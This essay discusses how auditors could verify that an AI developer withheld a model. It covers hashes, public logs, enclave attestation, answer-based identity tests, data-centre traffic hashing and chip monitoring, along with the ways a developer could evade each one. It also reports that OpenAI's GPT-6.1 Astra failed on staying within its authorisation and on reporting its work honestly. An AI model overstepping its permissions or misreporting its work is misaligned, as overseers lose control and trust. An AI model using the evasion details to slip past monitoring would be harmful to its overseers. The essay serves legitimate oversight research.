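The quickest way to find out whether embedded evaluators can do this work is to have them review a past decision. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra would be a good choice. An assessor could check dated drafts of the safeguards standard to establish whether OpenAI's leaders settled it before or after they saw how well Astra's safeguards worked. This would show whether they fitted the standard to the model. METR could do the same at Anthropic with the threshold for faster AI research, where it already has much of the evidence.

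A developer could also measure how much access an assessor needs. An outside organiser would copy the files on twenty past decisions and plant one error in each of ten copies, such as a missing test run, a different checkpoint or a wrong date on a change to the framework. One team would get only these files, while the other could also search the company's original messages and interview any employee. If both teams found nearly all the errors, a developer could reasonably refuse to give assessors access to its Slack. If the team with only the files missed most of them, access terms like Apollo's are too narrow for a compliance review.

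The experiment wouldn't show how either team would perform against a company that had both altered its messages and coached its staff. To detect that, assessors would need records held outside the company since before the launch.

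## Can records and computation show that a model was withheld?

A single copied conversation could prove that Larch had given a customer access to its model. To prove that it gave nobody access, Larch would have to account for every copy of the weights, every chip that could run them and everyone with a password. If Larch says it withheld a model over a safety finding, it is really making four claims:

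1. The model it tested is the one it was going to launch.
2. It didn't serve another copy of that model, or a close descendant, under a different name.
3. Nobody outside the company had access to the model between two stated dates.
4. It held the model back because of the finding.

Larch can support the claim about testing almost entirely with computer records. Such records can also show what Larch decided, but they can't show its reasons for the decision.

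### Fingerprints and public logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one number in a model's weights changes the hash completely. With SHA-256, a common type of hash, the chance that another file happens to match is about one in 10⁷⁷. Larch can therefore publish the hash of its weights without revealing them, and anyone who later examines a copy can check that it is the same file.

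Outsiders usually don't have even this much. According to the GPT-4.5 system card, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint" and had it for seven days. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the one they use tomorrow might be different models. In *Safety cases we can check together*, Tang proposes that developers publish an identity hash for every version they deploy.

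The hash also needs a date that Larch can't change later. The system for recording website certificates does this well. Each secure site has a certificate that confirms its identity, and the organisations that issue certificates enter them in public logs. A log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers every entry. Changing an old entry changes that final hash, so observers who kept the earlier one will notice. Proving that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes.

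Certificate logs work partly because the main browsers reject certificates that issuers haven't logged. AI has no equivalent check, so if Larch secretly gives a partner an unlogged model, the partner's software will still run it. A model's absence from the log therefore doesn't show that nobody is using it.

Larch could also abuse a log by filing too many entries. It could enter the hashes of ten checkpoints in January and reveal in March only the one that supports its account. Drug companies face a similar temptation to hide failed trials, which is one reason they have to register their trials. Larch should have to label one hash as its launch candidate and give a reason whenever it replaces it.

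### Proving which model took the test

A filed hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that the testers ran it. Hardware attestation can fill this gap. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. As the computer starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An outsider sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the operator can't reuse an old report, and then compares the list with the expected hashes.

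The software runs in an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts. Larch could load its weights and an outside tester could load the secret test networks without either seeing the other's files. Both would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the software would have to do what its published code suggests.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that connects a test to the product people use. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the hashes of the model, the test and the result. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded a model with the same hash before answering. The customer gets a signed record linking the answer to the test.

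Their prototype ran on ordinary processors, with a small Llama model that they had to compress to fit. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 for the same computation without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. It was also about 100 times slower than the graphics chip. Much of the added cost and slowness came from using ordinary processors. Nvidia's H100 graphics chip already supported enclaves at the time, and Trask and colleagues put the overhead there at less than 5%.

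In August 2026, Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Outside testers ran secret prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on one H100. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google's pilot was an advance on that trial because the testers' prompts and the model were both confidential.

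But the testers still had to trust Google. Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of its code was proprietary, and the testers accepted that they couldn't inspect everything. Flash Lite is also one of Google's smaller models. A model with trillions of parameters would need a cluster of enclaves, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

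An enclave also has to be configured securely. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system for processing messages with AI in enclaves, it found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking the hash. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to load harmful code while the attestation still looked correct, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Larch could cheat similarly if, after the hash was taken, it added an instruction telling its model to fail.

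### Recognising a model from its answers

Someone without access to Larch's computers can still compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a reference copy and from the interface they want to check, then calculate:

difference = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

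The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If both samples come from the same model, the difference between them should be close to zero. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. The researchers then checked 31 commercial interfaces that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One or two would be expected by chance.

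A tester looking for a withheld model this way would need samples of its answers. Larch's outside tester could keep some from February, but the public has none. The tester would also need access to the interface, and a private interface for two partners won't be on any list.

Even with both, the test is better at spotting changes than at catching evasion. If the answers differ clearly, the interface probably isn't serving an exact copy of the withheld model. But a little further training also changes the answers. Gao and colleagues detected such a change more than half the time after 42 training steps. So if Larch trained the withheld model slightly and sold it under a new name, the test would often correctly show that the two models weren't identical.

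Similar answers are weak evidence too, because the test misses some real changes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that passing it doesn't prove a seller is serving the model faithfully.

### From filing to audit

Suppose Larch wants to be able to prove later that it withheld its model. It could combine these tools as follows:

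1. On 1 February, Larch files its rule in a public log: twenty networks, a limit of ten break-ins, the computing allowance and the planned launch date of 1 March. The outside tester files a hash of the secret networks, so that nobody can swap them.
2. On 10 February, Larch files the hash of its launch candidate and of the software and instructions that go with it. It stores a sealed copy of all these files.
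3. The tester and Larch load the networks and the model into an enclave, which makes a log entry before every run. On 15 February it signs a record of eight break-ins and five runs that used up their allowance.
4. On 8 March the rerun gives eleven. Larch files a notice that it is withholding the model from everyone outside the company, along with a hash of the minutes of that decision.
5. For the next six months, Larch files the hash of every model it serves and names the model it came from. Equipment at its data centres records hashes of everything that goes in or out.
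6. In September an auditor opens the stored files, checks them against the log, examines samples of the traffic and interviews staff.

The log entry before each run matters because whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off. Without the entry, Larch could end a run that was going badly and start again without leaving a trace. The signed record should also include the hash of the rule. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, suggests a similar scheme for public agencies, which could prove which model and scoring rubric they had used without revealing either.

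Larch should add a long random number to the minutes before hashing them. Otherwise, someone could hash a few likely sentences, such as "We will not launch", and see whether one matched.

The company could store the weights itself, because the hash would expose any substitution. If it lost the copy, the auditor would have to treat the claim as unproven. Tang prefers escrow, with a schedule set in advance for revealing the model, for example once public models are more capable on every risk the company tracks. Revealing the model would let anyone repeat the test, though perhaps years later. Using an outside escrow agent would add another place from which the weights could be stolen.

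*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the design behind the traffic records in step 5. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash the traffic. Larch would keep the original data, and the auditor would hold only the hashes. Later the auditor would pick some hashes and require Larch to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared models produced the answers in that data.

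Sampling could work well here. If one in every thousand answers leaving Larch's data centres came from the withheld model, 3,000 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Larch could claim that such an answer came from a model it sells, but that model would be unlikely to give the same answer when the facility reran the prompt. Exact reruns are difficult because adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics chip can change the result. Researchers have a prototype that deals with this problem, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on AI verification.

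### How much computing hidden use needs

The whole September audit assumes that Larch has declared all its data centres. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared chips, so an auditor would need another way to detect them. The obvious way is to count chips or measure electricity, but whether that would work depends on how much use Larch wants to hide.

Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, the weights it uses for each token. It needs about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ per token. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then:

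chips needed = (tokens per day × 2 × 10¹¹) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

A trillion tokens a day takes about 5,800 chips, while a billion takes about six. A billion is still a lot of private use, enough for 1,000 engineers across ten partner companies to use a million tokens each a day. But six chips might not have enough memory to hold the model. If its weights fill a terabyte and each chip has 80 gigabytes, Larch needs at least 13.

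Suppose Larch has 100,000 chips, and an inspector can tell what a chip has been running. If 5,800 of them serve the withheld model, checking 50 at random gives a 95% chance of finding one. If only 13 do, checking 1,000 gives a 12% chance, and the inspector would have to check more than 20,000 to reach 95%.

If Larch's records account for 99% of its computing power, the missing 1% is 1,000 chips, enough to serve about 170 billion tokens a day. Power meters would not reveal use by a few partners either. Assuming each chip and its cooling draw a kilowatt, mass use takes 5.8 megawatts, but the partners' use takes only 13 kilowatts, which nobody would notice in a large data centre.

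Larch's own staff may also be using the model legitimately while it is withheld. Partners' use would then look like a little more internal use, even in a perfect record of what every chip had run. To detect this, the auditor would need to know who had received the model's answers.

The amount of traffic wouldn't expose the partners either. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that sending each token separately, as chatbots often do, adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each one. A billion tokens a day would then be 200 gigabytes, about 0.02% of what one ordinary data-centre link can carry in that time. The same link could send the terabyte of weights to another site in 80 seconds.

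*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-known system for monitoring chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, the developer would keep records of how training produced them, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The system targets large training runs, which need many specialised chips for weeks. Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer graphics chips.

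Computing records are therefore useful for detecting a secret mass release, but customers and journalists would expose that anyway. They are much less useful for detecting private access given to a few partners, which is the kind of release Larch could most easily hide.

### Models descended from the withheld one

Even if Larch never serves the withheld model again, it may serve a very similar one. One more step of training gives the model a new hash, and so does compressing it, which many developers do to save money. Larch can also distil the model by training a new one on its answers, and the new model may acquire the dangerous ability without sharing any of the original weights.

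Schnabl and colleagues handle compressed copies by having an enclave load the original, make the smaller version and sign a record linking the two hashes. They think the same step could cover further training. If Larch made every new model this way, the auditor could trace each one back through the models it came from.

This works only for descendants that Larch declares. To find undeclared ones, an inspector could compare models' weights inside an enclave that reveals only how similar they are. Light further training leaves most weights almost unchanged, while the corresponding weights of two separately trained models have little in common. But Larch could defeat a simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units, which would not change its answers. A distilled model's weights would show no sign of the original.

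Comparing models' answers might help, since Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually gave similar ones. But Larch's older, approved models belong to the same family as the withheld one, so similar answers wouldn't show that Larch had done anything wrong.

A complete ban on descendants would be wasteful, because pretraining is expensive and Larch may be able to fix whatever caused the bad finding. A better rule would apply the original limit to every model that Larch trains from the withheld weights or on the withheld model's answers, and require each one to pass the same test before release. Larch would have to declare how it had used those answers as training data. The auditor could check the declaration against Larch's data records, though a few thousand answers might be easy to hide in a huge dataset.

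### Documents and witnesses

Even if the auditor confirms that Larch tested the right model and kept it from everyone outside the company, Larch might have withheld it because it was short of chips, or because a rival's better model would have made the launch embarrassing. The auditor would also need to know whether Larch would have launched the model if the rerun on 8 March had found six break-ins instead of eleven.

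Dated records can rule out some explanations for a cancelled launch. If Larch cancelled the launch on 5 March, the result of 8 March can't have been the reason. If it had reserved chips, agreed prices and briefed customers, then cancelled everything on 9 March, the result looks much more likely to have been the reason. If it had never reserved enough chips to serve the public, it probably wasn't going to launch on time.

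A log can show the order of these events, but minutes written on the day of a decision can still be misleading. The auditor therefore still needs to read messages and hold private interviews, as in a compliance review. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that checking developers' claims takes deep, secure access and expert interpretation, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. METR wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers so that the public can be confident that developers follow their own policies.

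Larch may also have had several reasons for the delay. An executive worried about both the break-ins and the chip shortage can honestly call the delay a safety decision. If Larch's rule required it to stop at ten and nobody had proposed an exception, the auditor could still report that the finding would have been enough to stop the launch.

### What outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra

A Wall Street Journal report made public OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Other outlets described the decision in different ways. Mint used "pauses" in the headline of *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* but "scrapped" in the first sentence, while Hale (2026) used "pulls" in the headline of *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Readers will expect different things about what OpenAI will sell next depending on whether they read that the release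 was paused or cancelled.

Outsiders can't confirm from these accounts that OpenAI tested the model it was going to launch, because the accounts don't identify a checkpoint and different checkpoints can share a model name.

It is even harder to establish whether OpenAI has served a close descendant. OpenAI expected to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base for more reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language report. Reusing an expensive model is sensible, especially as OpenAI also planned to study what caused the problems. But a customer who tries a later GPT-6 model can't tell from its answers whether OpenAI built it on that base.

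GPT-6.1 Astra's absence from public sale doesn't rule out private access. Even a long delay, such as the four-month delay for Claude Mythos described in *Beware delaying public deployment*, doesn't show that nobody outside the company had the model. OpenAI could publish a list of everyone who had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders would have to take its word that the list was complete.

The public evidence about OpenAI's reasons is better, though it comes mostly from one official. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint reports that Jain also described a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and stopping it from taking unauthorised steps.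 These reasons are specific and somewhat unflattering, which makes them more believable than a general statement about caution. Neither Mint nor Rai gives a score or reports when OpenAI set the bar.

An outsider can confirm only that the model isn't on public sale under that name. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's files could probably establish which checkpoint failed and why the company held it back, but would have more trouble showing that no partner had ever used it.

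### Deployed tools and a trial worth running

| Tool | What it can help to show | State of use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and public logs | Which file existed on a date | Routine for software and websites, but not for identifying frontier models |
| Hardware attestation | Which model took a test or answered a prompt | In consumer products; a one-chip pilot with a proprietary model |
| Identity tests from outside | That an interface isn't serving an exact copy | Usable now by anyone with reference answers |
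| Rerunning logged prompts | Whether the declared model gave an answer | Prototypes |
| Hashing data-centre traffic | Whether outsiders received undeclared answers | A design |
| Usage records on chips | Whether large amounts of computing are unaccounted for | Research |

Companies already use attestation outside AI testing. If users opt in, Google's Recorder app sends their transcripts to an enclave, where a small model sorts them by topic, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Checking such systems takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025), a security company, used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, including its attestation. A developer that changed its software every week couldn't get a review like that for every change.

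Current enclaves generally don't suit frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a particular model gave an answer, without revealing its weights, and could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. Generating these proofs has been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, though researchers are closing the gap. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs each answer so that people can trace it to a particular set of weights.

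On-chip records are further from being ready to use. *The AI regulator's toolbox* lists chip "odometers", which would count how much computing a chip had done, among the mechanisms still in research. Another proposal, from Mauricio Baker of the think tank RAND, would have a data centre prove what its chips' memory contained, or that the memory had been erased. If an inspector's random data filled a chip's memory, the chip would have no room for a hidden model. This method would also cover only the chips the inspector knew about.

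A developer could test these tools by trying to evade them. It would take a retired model and declare it withheld for twenty weeks. Each Monday an outside organiser would toss a coin, and on heads a team inside the company would secretly break the promise. One week the team might give two partners access, and another week it might sell a lightly retrained copy or move the weights to an undeclared site. One group of auditors would get the logs, traffic hashes and chip records, while a second would get only documents and interviews.

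Both groups would have to name the weeks in which the company had cheated. Guessing would get all twenty right less than once in a million attempts. If the auditors with technical records caught the private access and the others didn't, regulators would have good reason to require traffic records. If neither group noticed the weights leaving for an undeclared site, regulators should give priority to tracking chips from the time they leave the factory. False accusations would count too, because a system that often accuses honest developers won't last.
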